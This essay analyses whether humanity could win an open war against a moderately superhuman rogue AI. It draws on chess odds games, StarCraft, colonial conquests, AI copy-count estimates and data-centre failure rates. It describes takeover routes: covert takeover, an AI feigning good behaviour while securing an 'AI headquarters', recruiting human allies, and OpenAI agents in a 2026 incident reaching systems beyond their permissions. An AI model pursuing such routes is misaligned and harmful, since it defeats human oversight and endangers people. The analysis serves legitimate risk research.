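# Could humans defeat a moderately superhuman AI, and what would a long war cost?

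## What "moderately superhuman" and "open conflict" mean

AI risk researchers have long considered that AI systems might try to take power by force. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, observed that most of this discussion follows a single story, in which a research group builds an AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. Armies and governments play little part in that story. In a less studied case, the AI is better than any person at most mental work, but either side could win a war between it and humans.

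A *moderately superhuman AI* is an AI, or group of AI copies, that outperforms the best humans at most mental tasks but could still lose a fight with humanity. *Open conflict* is a large-scale, sustained and violent struggle in which both sides know they are fighting. The AI side would normally be a *rogue AI*, one that acts against its developers' intentions and outside any human group's control. Its aim might be *takeover*, in which AIs whose goals conflict with human ones (misaligned AIs) seize effectively all power. Gaining power through trades with humans that the AIs honour does not count as takeover.

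### The range of capability

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* gives the clearest account of this middle range. In it, the philosopher Goldstein tries to apply the academic literature on the causes of war to AI. He considers AIs that have goals in conflict with humanity's, can anticipate an opponent's decisions and plan around them, and have what he calls human-level power. Much weaker systems might also have conflicting goals, but they would pose little risk. Models of strategy would be useless for vastly stronger ones, just as a person who steps on an anthill does not weigh up the ants' response, because the ants can do the person almost no harm. Between these extremes lies a wide "middle" in which an AI would face a hard choice between fighting, waiting and making a deal.

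Goldstein's phrase "human-level power" can mislead because power and intelligence are different. A system could out-think every general and still command no factories, fuel or soldiers. His range also includes groups of AIs whose combined power rivals that of a state, so the comparison is with humanity as an organised opponent rather than one clever person.

The word "superintelligence" can also refer to systems below the top of the range. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) use it for AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, which is probably beyond the middle of the range. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) define it as a system more capable than large organisations of humans, and they stress that such a system would not be omnipotent. A company of 100,000 people is far more capable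 than any individual but would still lose a war against everyone else. Some systems that meet the DeepMind definition could therefore be moderately superhuman.

If a moderately superhuman AI is defined as one that could still lose, then humans could defeat it by definition. The open questions are how likely they would be to do so and how long a real AI would stay within that range. Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute", the combined result of better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year (1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which they round down). How that growth translates into ability is much less certain, and they allow that progress could run into limits by the end of the decade. The pace matters a good deal. A reader commenting on *the problem*, a text about AI takeover on the forum LessWrong, argues that if AIs about as good as humans at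 broad skills exist for several years before wildly superhuman ones, the case for takeover becomes substantially more complicated, because the stronger systems would arrive in a changed world.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom separated three ways an AI can be ahead of people, which are speed, numbers and quality of thought. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, quote his definition of a speed superintelligence as one that "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". They also repeat his comparison of neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second, with processors that run at about two billion cycles a second. That ratio of ten million does not mean that an AI thinks ten million times faster, because, as Trazzi and Yampolskiy point out, the brain does far more of its work in parallel.

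Bostrom uses "collective superintelligence" to mean many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing mind. It works best on jobs that divide into parts. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet: a person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once find it only a little sooner than one. Digital minds still have an advantage over human teams because anyone with the hardware can copy them, and the copies may share goals and even memories. Cautiously assuming that costs fall fourfold each year, Genewein and colleagues calculate that AI work costing $1 billion today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years.

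People disagree about how much an AI gains from having more copies. One reader of the guide reported that, judging by four lists of significant advances, scientific output per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries, and one of them knew of no evidence that would distinguish between the explanations. Under either explanation, a million copies would not necessarily be a million times as dangerous as one.

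Quality is the hardest of these advantages to measure. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot in practice do at all, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, gives the example of chimpanzees, who would lose a war against humans even if the two species were equal in number. An AI with that large an advantage would be well above the middle range. An AI with a modest lead in quality, combined with speed and many copies, fits the range more easily, although enough speed or enough copies might also put it above that range.

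AI systems in late 2026 already do some work that would make a human specialist stand out. Genewein and colleagues list runs that constructed a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, moved a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and found, checked and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand weaknesses in the core of the Linux operating system. Several of these results rest on the developers' own reports, and the computing was expensive. The organisation METR measures the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. In "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" (May 2026), it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. Goldstein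 notes that there is no obvious way to turn a percentage of correct test answers into a percentage chance of winning a war, and the same is true of task lengths and the feats listed above. A benchmark measures only one side, but the danger of an attacking ability depends on the defences it meets, as Sotala argues in the case of biological weapons. There has also been no earlier war between AIs and humans to calibrate a forecast against, and an AI may behave quite differently outside its tests.

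### Decisive strategic advantage

Resistance stops mattering once an AI has what Bostrom calls a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other assets "sufficient to enable it [the AI] to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, 2016). An AI with this lead is no longer moderately superhuman. It might not use the lead, though, and *A Model of Pathways* does not treat the mere existence of such an AI as a catastrophe.

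"World domination" is hard to test for. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes a more concrete standard, under which an actor has a decisive strategic advantage if it can, alone and with plausible political will, stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own while it continues to develop. Domination in this sense need not involve a war, although it will usually be backed by the possibility of force. For example, an enforceable treaty that put all advanced AI research under one group of countries would qualify.

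Other writers doubt that a lead in AI turns into domination so easily. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which concerns competition between states, suggests that a very advanced AI might give its owner a decisive advantage over rivals with today's AI but not over rivals only slightly behind. The same point applies to a war with a rogue AI, because people who still control capable AIs would be much harder to beat than people who do not. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) adds that a decisive military advantage would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. That condition applies less well to a rogue AI because, as Goldstein points out, AIs may have no cities or civilians to threaten, and their data centres may stand inside human cities.

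An AI could do terrible damage even if it had no prospect of domination. Sotala uses the term *major strategic advantage* for this lower threshold, at which an AI can pose a catastrophic risk to human society. He defines a catastrophe as something that seriously damages human well-being worldwide and kills at least ten million people. A moderately superhuman AI might well cross that threshold.

A moderately superhuman AI might start a fight it could lose instead of making a deal with humans. AISafety.info suggests that a weak AI may obey humans, one of roughly equal power may trade with them, and a sufficiently capable one may try to seize control. But Sotala argues that if several AIs are developing at once, each may expect another to move first, and an AI with poor odds now may attack because it expects worse odds later. It may want only enough room to act on its own and resist stronger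 AIs, rather than the whole world. Goldstein reaches a similar worry through the bargaining model of war, in which two sides fight, despite the damage to both, when they disagree about who would win or cannot trust each other to keep a deal.

### Open conflict and its neighbours

Goldstein uses "war" for any "large-scale, violent, sustained conflict, fought for the sake of achieving some goal". Open conflict adds the condition that both sides know about it. The AI side could be one powerful agent, a swarm of identical copies, or a coalition of different AIs, and it need not have a government. The fighting could resemble a civil war or a guerrilla campaign more than a war between states. The war could be limited, with each side trying to improve its position for a later settlement, or total, with each trying to incapacitate the other.

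Suppose copies of a rogue AI hold data centres and factories in three countries with the help of some human allies. Governments announce that they will destroy the copies. For fourteen months, the two sides openly attack each other's machines, power supplies and communications.

A *covert takeover* might begin with the same AI but never reach open conflict. For example, the AI might run communications and logistics for several governments and spend two years secretly gathering money, allies and access. By the time ministers discover that nobody receives their orders any longer, the AI has won, and people never had the chance to organise a defence.

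In a *gradual loss of human influence*, nobody has to attack. Companies hand purchasing to AIs, then hiring, then strategy, while governments do much the same with budgets and policing. The services are good and each step is profitable. Thirty years later, people could not take the decisions back if they tried, and there is no single moment when they lost control. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) makes a related distinction between decisive catastrophes, which arrive through abrupt large-scale events, and accumulative ones. A war that drags on for years fits neither category well, which may be partly why so few people have studied it.

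A *failed attempt* ends before it becomes a sustained struggle. For example, a rogue AI copies itself to outside servers and disrupts hospitals in one region, but its operators notice within hours and engineers shut down every copy by the third day. OpenAI's containment of its own agents after the attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 was roughly similar, though on a far smaller scale and without an evident bid for power.

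These cases can turn into one another. Investigators might uncover a covert takeover halfway through and trigger an open war. Sotala describes "wars of the desperate AIs", in which several systems with low chances of success attack anyway and do catastrophic damage before people contain them. Whether that counts as a series of failed attempts or as open conflict depends mostly on how long containment takes.

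### Winning, duration and deaths

Who wins such a war, how long the fighting lasts and how many people die are separate questions, though discussions often blur them. An AI with a major strategic advantage could kill ten million people and still lose, while another could win and leave almost everyone alive if it needed only control. A short war could be deadlier than a long one if most of the killing came in a single attack. In a long war, people could die mainly from the loss of food, power, medicine or order rather than from weapons, and these are called *indirect deaths*. The probability that an AI wins is therefore different from the probability of extinction, and neither measures how long the war would last.

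The possible endings fall into six groups. Sotala's figure of ten million deaths is a convenient but arbitrary line between a quick human victory and one with heavy losses.

| Ending | Who holds power afterwards | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Quick human victory | Humans | The fighting lasts days or weeks and kills fewer than ten million people |
| Costly human victory | Humans | The war is long, or kills ten million people or more, or both |
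| Stalemate | Both sides, in part | Neither side can defeat the other and they reach no agreement |
| Settlement | Both sides, on agreed terms | The two sides make a deal, before or after heavy fighting, and keep it |
| AI victory with survivors | AIs | AIs take effectively all power, and some or most people live |
| Extinction | AIs, or nobody | No humans remain |

Humans could go extinct without the AI winning, because an attack that killed everyone could also wreck the power stations and factories the AI depended on. The quick human victory overlaps with the failed attempt, and they differ only in the length and scale of the fighting.

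Some of these endings may not last. A stalemate would favour whichever side could grow faster during it. Even a human victory could leave people more vulnerable. Sotala warns that a catastrophe short of extinction could weaken institutions and make long-term planning harder, so that the next AI to escape control did more damage than the last.

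## How far greater resources can make up for lesser skill

At the start of an open conflict, humans would hold nearly all the territory, weapons and factories, and would have far more people on their side. The AI's main advantage would be skill. Nobody can measure how much skill it would need to offset its shortage of resources in a real war, but chess players have measured something similar through *odds games*, in which the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. Chess is a useful comparison because computer programs (engines) have been far better than any human for about two decades, and because players' skill is measured by a numerical rating.

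### An amateur against Stockfish

The Elo system predicts a result from the gap between two ratings. If D is the opponent's rating minus one's own, the expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Two equal players have D = 0 and each expects 0.5. A player rated 400 points below the opponent expects 1/11, or about 9%.

The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, used odds games to test whether people could beat a cleverer AI. He estimated his own rating at about 1,100, well below a master's 2,200, and played Stockfish 14, an engine with an estimated rating of 3,549. The rating gap, D, is therefore 2,449, which gives him about one chance in 1.3 million in an ordinary game. He removed pieces from Stockfish's side and played it at the strongest setting on the chess site Lichess. The last column below is calculated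 from his win rates using the Elo formula.

| Stockfish plays without | Games | Result for titotal | Win rate he reports | Implied cost to Stockfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rook | About 50 | 1 win, at least 1 draw | About 2% | About 1,770 points |
| Two bishops | 4 described | 2 wins, 2 losses | About 50% | About 2,450 points |
| A queen | 10 | 1 loss | About 90% | About 2,830 points |

The score with two-bishop odds was even, so E = 0.5, which the formula gives only when D = 0. Stockfish without its bishops therefore performed like a player rated 1,100. At full strength it is rated 3,549, so the handicap was worth 3,549 − 1,100 = 2,449 points. For rook odds, a 2% score means D is about 676, so the engine performed like a player rated nearly 1,800. titotal also converted his results into the rating a person would need to score equally well against the full engine. He gave about 2,750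 for rook odds, but the formula gives about 2,870.

These numbers are rough. A 50% score over four games is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 93%, which alone could shift the implied handicap by about 450 points in either direction. titotal's rating of 1,100 came from an online calculator that converts Lichess ratings, and the Elo formula is unreliable across such large gaps. But the queen-odds result is hard to attribute to luck, and titotal still won easily when he let the engine search deeper.

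He avoided large blunders and exchanged pieces whenever he could. By the usual count (queen 9, rook 5, bishop and knight 3, pawn 1), he began the queen-odds games with 39 points against 30, a lead of 30%. Once both sides had exchanged all their bishops and knights, he had 27 against 18, a lead of 50%, and Stockfish had fewer pieces to set traps with. Rook odds went badly because a rook usually sits in the corner until late in the game. He was in effect playing the opening on equal terms, and by the time he could use his extra rook, he had lost most of his lead. Human reserves that took a year to mobilise might be of similarly little help against an AI that moved quickly.

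titotal was replying to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and had compared humanity fighting an advanced AI to an amateur facing a grandmaster. Miles thought the details of such a fight hardly mattered, since the amateur would lose anyway. titotal's answer was that an amateur can beat even Stockfish if he starts with an extra queen, so that at some level of disadvantage no amount of intelligence is enough. He did not claim to know what the equivalent of a queen would be in a real war, except that it would have to be far more than 30% more people.

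A material lead in chess is also worth less to weak players, who soon lose it. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimated that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to a player near international master level (roughly 2,400), perhaps 600 to a player rated 1,800 and about 50 to an average eight-year-old. Humanity's factories and armies would likewise count for less if governments used them incompetently or could not agree on how to use them.

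### Engines trained to play from behind

The main objection to titotal's experiment is that Stockfish was not built to give odds. An ordinary engine chooses moves as if its opponent will reply about as well as it would. When it is a queen down, it therefore rates every line of play as lost and does not favor the complicated positions in which a human would go wrong. A strong human giving odds, by contrast, avoids exchanges and sets the opponent difficult problems.

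Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, ran a version of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, at queen odds against a fixed opponent and varied the number of positions it examined before each move. With ordinary search, it won 23% of games at 100 positions and 35% at 800, but only 25% at 20,000. The deeper search modelled the opponent as making increasingly strong replies, and the engine's play drifted back towards ordinary chess. Joshi's alternative search stops refining the opponent's replies after a set number of visits, then samples from that fixed, imperfect set. The engine can therefore keep improving its own moves without assuming that the opponent is improving too. With this search, it won 37% of games at 100 positions, 58% at 800 and 82% at 20,000.

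The developers of the Leela odds engines also trained networks for particular handicaps. Kaufman explained in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that each network learned from between 100,000 and 500,000 games, typically between a Leela network and others that imitate human play. This let the engines learn which mistakes people tend to make. The project relies on volunteers and consumer graphics cards, and Kaufman runs the bots on his home computers.

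Queen-odds bots improved quickly. The first had no special training and played at about 1,800 on Lichess's rapid scale, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*. Kaufman had once thought a rating of around 1,400 was enough to beat any possible opponent at queen odds, but by March 2025, in the forum thread *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (2025), he had raised that figure by nearly 1,000 points for rapid chess. titotal, whose Lichess rapid rating was 1,600, had scored 90% against Stockfish at queen odds. If an even score against the bot now takes a rating of 2,400, the Elo formula gives him an expected score of about 1%. This is only an illustration, and another forum member thought 2,400 too high, but at 2,200 titotal's expected score would still be only about 3%.

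The results against titled players are just as striking. Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) describes an unofficial knight-odds match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. An earlier engine, Komodo Dragon, had won only 3 and lost 10 of 21 games against grandmasters at that handicap. Kaufman added blitz results against three of the world's top fifty players in the thread *Amazing results of LeelaKnightOdds-Dev* (2024). The rook-odds results below come from *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and the queen-for-knight result from *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), both by Leela Chess Zero. The full queen-odds result comes from the March 2025 thread. Times are minutes per player plus seconds added for each move.

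| Engine plays without | Human opponents | Time | Result for the engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Lenderman | 15+10 | Won 14, drew 2, lost 2 |
| A knight | Three top-fifty grandmasters | 3+2 | Won 27, drew 11, lost 0 |
| A rook | Top-fifty grandmasters | Mostly 3+2 | Won 39, drew 11, lost 9 |
| A rook | Titled players in Jerusalem | 90+30 | Won 9, drew 5, lost 3 |
| A queen, for the human's knight | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | 3+1 | Lost 14–20 |
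| A queen | Nikita Petrov, grandmaster | 1+0 in the games with a stated time | Won 79, drew 15, lost 21 |

Hikaru Nakamura, one of the strongest blitz players alive, lost to the chess engine Leela 14–2 at knight odds and 9.5–4.5 at rook odds, and drew a match of very fast games at queen odds (Kaufman, 2025, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*). In the queen-for-knight challenge of March 2026, several other grandmasters and nine international masters failed to reach an even score before Xiong won the prize. Xiong had a losing record on his first day.

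Most of these games were very fast, which favours the engine. Christopher Whittington, a chess programmer, objected that people make too many simple oversights at that speed for blitz to prove anything. Kaufman replied in *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026) that the bots would perform several hundred points worse in long games. LeelaRookOdds performed at 2,321 in slow games at the tournament in Jerusalem in November 2025, compared with 2,909 in blitz against elite grandmasters. The opponents differed, so the comparison is imperfect, but giving people about thirty times as long to think seems to have lowered the bot's performance by roughly 600 points.

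Even so, the results of the slow games did not match titotal's account. The bot moved at blitz speed and played up to twelve games at once on a single graphics card, yet it still beat masters who had an extra rook, 90 minutes and prize money to play for. The Leela Chess Zero project found that everyone who won a rook-odds game had an accuracy score of at least 97%, while some players lost with scores of 90–92%. Kaufman now estimates that a player needs a rating of about 2,400 to break even in slow chess with rook odds, and about 2,600 with knight odds.

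titotal's general claim survives, because a large enough lead still wins and Xiong's result shows roughly where the limit lies in one kind of game. His numbers do not. The lead he needed against Stockfish greatly understated what he would need against an opponent designed to exploit human mistakes, and hobbyists exposed the error within a few years without any change to the rules. Anyone estimating how large a margin humans would need against an AI should expect similar errors, especially if the estimate comes from watching systems that were not trying to win from behind.

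### What chess leaves out

Chess players can both see the whole board, but in a war each side would have to guess where the other's forces were, and the AI might conceal that it was hostile. One reader of titotal's essay replied that detecting a rogue AI early is a contest of intelligence, so people cannot assume they would catch it while it was weak. An AI could also often wait to act, whereas a chess engine has to begin when the clock starts. Open conflict from a weak position would then happen mainly when people discovered the AI before it was ready or when it expected its chances to get worse.

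Chess pieces also cannot change sides. An AI might bribe or persuade people, or exploit existing quarrels between states, and every person it won over would move resources from the human side to its own. Humans could gain allies too. titotal suggests that a less intelligent AI under human control might help defeat a much more intelligent rogue one.

A chess player also cannot invent a new piece, and titotal accepts that new technology, secrecy and betrayal would all tend to favour the more intelligent side. But a new weapon still needs materials, tests and a factory, and the gap in resources could be far larger in the real world than the loss of a queen. He imagines the world's armies combined against an AI that still relies on humans for electricity and servers.

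War allows more possible actions than chess, which could make skill matter either more or less. In noughts and crosses, a child who has learned the right moves can draw against any opponent, however intelligent. Chess leaves much more room for superior play, and many writers on AI risk expect the real world to leave more still. But war also involves luck and unpredictable events, which may outweigh even much better judgement in a single contest. A weather forecaster with a computer a thousand times faster would still struggle to say whether it will rain on a particular day next year. Nobody has good evidence about which of these effects is stronger in war.

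Real-time strategy games are a closer model. In StarCraft II, for example, players act simultaneously as they gather resources, build factories and armies, and scout a mostly hidden map. A player with a working economy can replace what it loses. The growth of that economy matters more than its starting size. Suppose one side begins with a tenth of the other's income but grows 10% faster each minute. It would catch up in about 24 minutes, unless the richer side attacked first.

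These games also let a faster player act more often, whereas a chess engine has to wait for its opponent's reply after each move. Experienced people routinely beat the built-in computer players of strategy games, even when the designers give the computer extra resources. This suggests that skill can outweigh extra resources, but those computer players are often crude, and the people are the more skilful side in these games.

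DeepMind's AlphaStar is a more relevant opponent. Vinyals and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2019 that it had reached a level above 99.8% of ranked human players at StarCraft II, but good players could find weaknesses in it. Grzegorz Komincz, a professional known as MaNa, lost five games to one version and then beat another in a live match in January 2019. He repeatedly flew a few units into its base, and AlphaStar kept pulling its main army back to deal with them. Both sides started these games with equal resources, so we can't tell directly from them how many extra factories would make up for a given lack of skill. A StarCraft version of the Leela matches could test that, but there seems to be no record of one on a comparable scale. Such a test would still leave out new inventions and human allies who might change sides.

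### Conquerors and insurgents

History includes those missing elements, but it can't be controlled as a game can. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, looked at three cases in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and the Aztec capital fell in 1521. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. In the decade before Cortés landed, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque seized a series of ports with small fleets and gave Portugal control of much of the Indian Ocean trade. Kokotajlo argues that the invaders' advantages in technology and experience were real but not overwhelming, so a small group may not need a vast lead to take over a large region quickly.

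Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs made up most of the army that besieged the Aztec capital with Cortés, and smallpox killed many of the defenders. Pizarro arrived just as the Incas were ending a civil war. Afonso also took advantage of local rivalries, though disease does not explain his victories, since people around the Indian Ocean had long been exposed to the same illnesses as Europeans. Worryingly, an AI could also gain an army by taking sides in other people's quarrels. If it did, counting only the soldiers it started with would badly underestimate its strength.

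Three successes are also weak evidence of how often such attempts work. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four of them are known to have survived. A fair estimate would need a list of all the small expeditions, including the forgotten ones. The Aztecs and Incas also knew nothing about Europe when the invaders arrived, whereas people have built AIs, studied them and argued for years about whether they might attack.

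Ivan Arreguín-Toft's *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001) examined conflicts between 1800 and 1998 in which one side had at least five times the other's material power, measured by armed forces and population. The stronger side won about 71% of them, but the weaker side's share of wins rose from about 12% in the first half of the nineteenth century to about 55% between 1950 and 1998.

Arreguín-Toft argues that the outcome depends on whether the two sides use the same kind of strategy. If both fight in the same way, for example with conventional armies in open battle, greater resources usually decide the result, and the stronger side won 76% of such wars. If the weaker side answers a conventional attack with guerrilla warfare, the war drags on and the stronger side may give up. Weaker sides won 63% of the wars in which the two approaches differed.

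Many of the losers in these later wars had better technology and more professional armies as well as more resources. The United States in Vietnam and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan won most battles but did not gain control of either country. This counts against an easy AI victory, since an AI that defeated every army might still have to govern or suppress billions of people who knew their own territory and had nowhere else to go. In the conquest of Mexico, by contrast, the fall of a single capital decided most of the war.

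At the start, though, the AI would be the materially weaker side, and it might fight like an insurgent itself. The political scientist Andrew Mack argued in 1975 that great powers lose small wars because they have less at stake than their opponents, so their political support at home runs out first. Humans fighting a rogue AI, however, would have no safe home country to withdraw to. Guerrillas also usually need a population that shelters and feeds them. An AI would instead need computers and electricity, which are harder to hide than people with rifles, unless it had human supporters to hide them. Arreguín-Toft's percentages therefore cannot be used as odds for either side.

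### Intelligence and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Human brains have changed little over thousands of years, yet modern people can do far more than their ancestors because they have better tools, accumulated knowledge and large institutions. On this view, an AI's power would depend on what people connected it to and allowed it to do, and people using AI tools would become more capable too. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that societies should concentrate on limiting the power of AI systems, however intelligent they become.

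This is a good reason to distrust any argument that greater intelligence alone guarantees victory. An engine rated 3,549 loses if its opponent has enough extra pieces. But intelligence can also be used to gain power. Cortés arrived with 500 men and persuaded thousands more to fight beside him, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 reached systems they had no permission to use, so limits on an AI's power work only if it cannot find a way around them.

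Narayanan and Kapoor expect an AI to be slow to turn its skill into resources, because organisations adopt technology gradually and can restrict what it does. People who expect a rapid takeover think an AI could acquire money, allies and machines before anyone noticed. Chess odds games cannot settle this disagreement, because the engine has to play the whole game with the pieces it was given. The value of humans' greater resources depends on how long humans can keep the AI from acquiring them.

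## What the AI side would need to keep fighting

A rogue AI would start with few weapons or factories, but it could make copies of itself. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) that AIs no cleverer than people could defeat humanity by outnumbering it. He compares them to a huge, fast-growing population of skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. He says people would worry about that, and should worry about AIs without bodies for the same reason.

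### How many copies there could be

Karnofsky's calculation relies on the fact that training an AI takes far more computing than running it. Using figures from a forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra, he imagined an AI that arrives around 2036 and can do anything a person could do by working remotely. He assumed that training it takes 10^30 arithmetic operations and that each copy then needs 10^14 operations a second. The same amount of computing would therefore provide

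10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

of running time, or about 300 million years. The developer could run 300 million copies for a year each. That is over 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to fit more copies onto each chip, so their number might soon reach billions.

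The AIs would also need computers that people could not easily shut down. Karnofsky expects hostile AIs to behave well for a long time while they acquire what he calls an "AI headquarters", property where they can safely operate servers and factories. Human allies might own it on paper, which would make it hard for the authorities to recognise. He argues that keeping AI scarce might not prevent this, because a single escaped AI could copy itself onto any computers it rented or broke into.

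Of Karnofsky's inputs, the training run of 10^30 operations looks least like AI in 2026. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated that the hardware running OpenAI's models could perform about 10^25 operations a day. At that rate, the training run would take about 270 years. If an AI of human ability arrived early, after a training run of, say, 10^27 operations, and each copy needed as much computing power as Karnofsky assumed, his method would give about 300,000 copies for a year instead of 300 million.

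The computing power needed to run a copy is just as uncertain. Dividing OpenAI's computing capacity by a common estimate of the human brain's gives only about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI instead counted tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. GPT-5 produced roughly 19 trillion tokens a day, while a person thinks the equivalent of about 240,000 in a working day, which would imply 80 million workers. But on a set of software tasks, GPT-5 used between 0.8 and 8 million tokens to match a day of human work, which implies only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining the two comparisons gave 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million, and only for tasks that AI could already do.

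Hardware has since grown quickly. An October 2026 report, summarised in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, estimated that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents based on frontier models at once, or billions based on efficient open models. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* adds that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that by the end of 2027 one leading company would use 6% of its computing to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed, equivalent to 50 million at human speed.

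Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies therefore look reachable within a few years, although running them would take much of the world's hardware, not just one developer's. The quality of the workers is a bigger gap. When Epoch AI tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's work in November 2026, none met its standard for an employee. Millions of copies may also be hard to coordinate. Phil Trammell, writing for Epoch AI in July 2026, argued that even fully automated research could stall because it is difficult to divide work among so many researchers and combine the results.

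### Keeping the machines running

An AI needs working chips to keep its copies running. Each chip combines an advanced processor with high-speed memory in special packaging, and a shortage of any of the three stops production. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints*, four chip designers used over 90% of the world's supply of this memory and packaging in 2025. An AI at war with the companies and governments that control such a narrow supply chain would struggle to buy replacements.

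The chips also need electricity, usually from a grid that people operate. Backup generators typically hold enough fuel for a few days at most. Nearly all the electricity turns into heat, so the chips have to shut down within minutes if the cooling stops.

Even with power and cooling, computer parts fail. Meta trained its Llama 3 model for 54 days on 16,384 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, and recorded 419 unexpected interruptions. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* converts this to one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours. Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions* attributes 148 of the interruptions to faulty GPUs, 72 to GPU memory and 35 to network switches and cables.

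In a newer Meta design, each tray of two GPUs has a fault every 20,000 hours on average, and each rack of 36 trays has a rack-level fault every 10,000 hours (Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani, 2026, *Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs*). If either kind of fault puts a tray out of action, the average tray lasts 1 / (1/20,000 + 1/10,000), or about 6,670 hours.

These rates give a rough idea of how an abandoned data centre would decline. Suppose nobody repairs anything, power and cooling never fail, and faults are permanent and occur at random at a constant rate. If M is the average number of hours before a GPU fails, the share still working after t hours is e^(−t/M).

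| What counts as a loss | M (hours) | After 1 month | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU for each GPU or memory fault in the Llama 3 run | 96,500 | 99% | 96% | 91% | 76% |
| One GPU for each interruption in the Llama 3 run | 50,000 | 99% | 92% | 84% | 59% |
| A tray for each tray fault and a whole rack for each rack fault, at the newer design's rates | 6,670 | 90% | 52% | 27% | 2% |

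The last row is probably too pessimistic, because Quirk and colleagues include faults that software can clear without a technician. The first two rows may be too optimistic. The Llama 3 servers held eight GPUs each, and if every interruption had permanently disabled a whole server, only 25% of the GPUs would have been working after a year. On these assumptions, an abandoned cluster loses between a tenth and three quarters of its processors in the first year.

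Technicians make a big difference. With the 24-hour repairs Quirk and colleagues assume, only about 0.4% of trays would be out of action at any time. But their cluster of nearly 74,000 GPUs would have about 47 faults a day, and someone would have to handle those that software could not fix.

But an AI that had lost every human worker would probably run out of electricity long before it ran out of chips. The table leaves out power cuts, fires and worn-out pumps, any of which can stop a whole building at once.

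### Whether an AI could survive without people

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI looks at least as deadly as if "everybody on the face of the Earth suddenly falls over dead". The research group AI Impacts replied that an AI that killed everyone today would probably doom itself. It would lose the people who run the power grid, and it would soon need new GPUs, which last about five to seven years. Making GPUs takes one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Each step depends on a few companies in different countries, whose engineers learned much of what they know on the job and never wrote it down.

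AI Impacts accepts that the AI might be able to work out how to do all this by itself, but points out that it would be risking its future on skills it had never tried. If it practised first, people would have a much better chance of noticing, because it is easier to see that an AI is making semiconductors or maintaining its own power grid than to find out whether it is lying about its goals.

The argument applies only to an AI that cares about the long term. An AI with no such goals might destroy itself along with everyone else, as some murderers do, although it would have less reason to seize power. One reader complained that the essay doesn't work through the problem from the AI's side and so misses partial solutions.

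The AI side's most obvious option is to keep people alive and working. Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, acknowledged in January 2026 that AIs might rule the world while still depending on humans for important physical tasks. The AI Impacts argument is therefore much stronger against early extinction than against an AI victory that leaves survivors.

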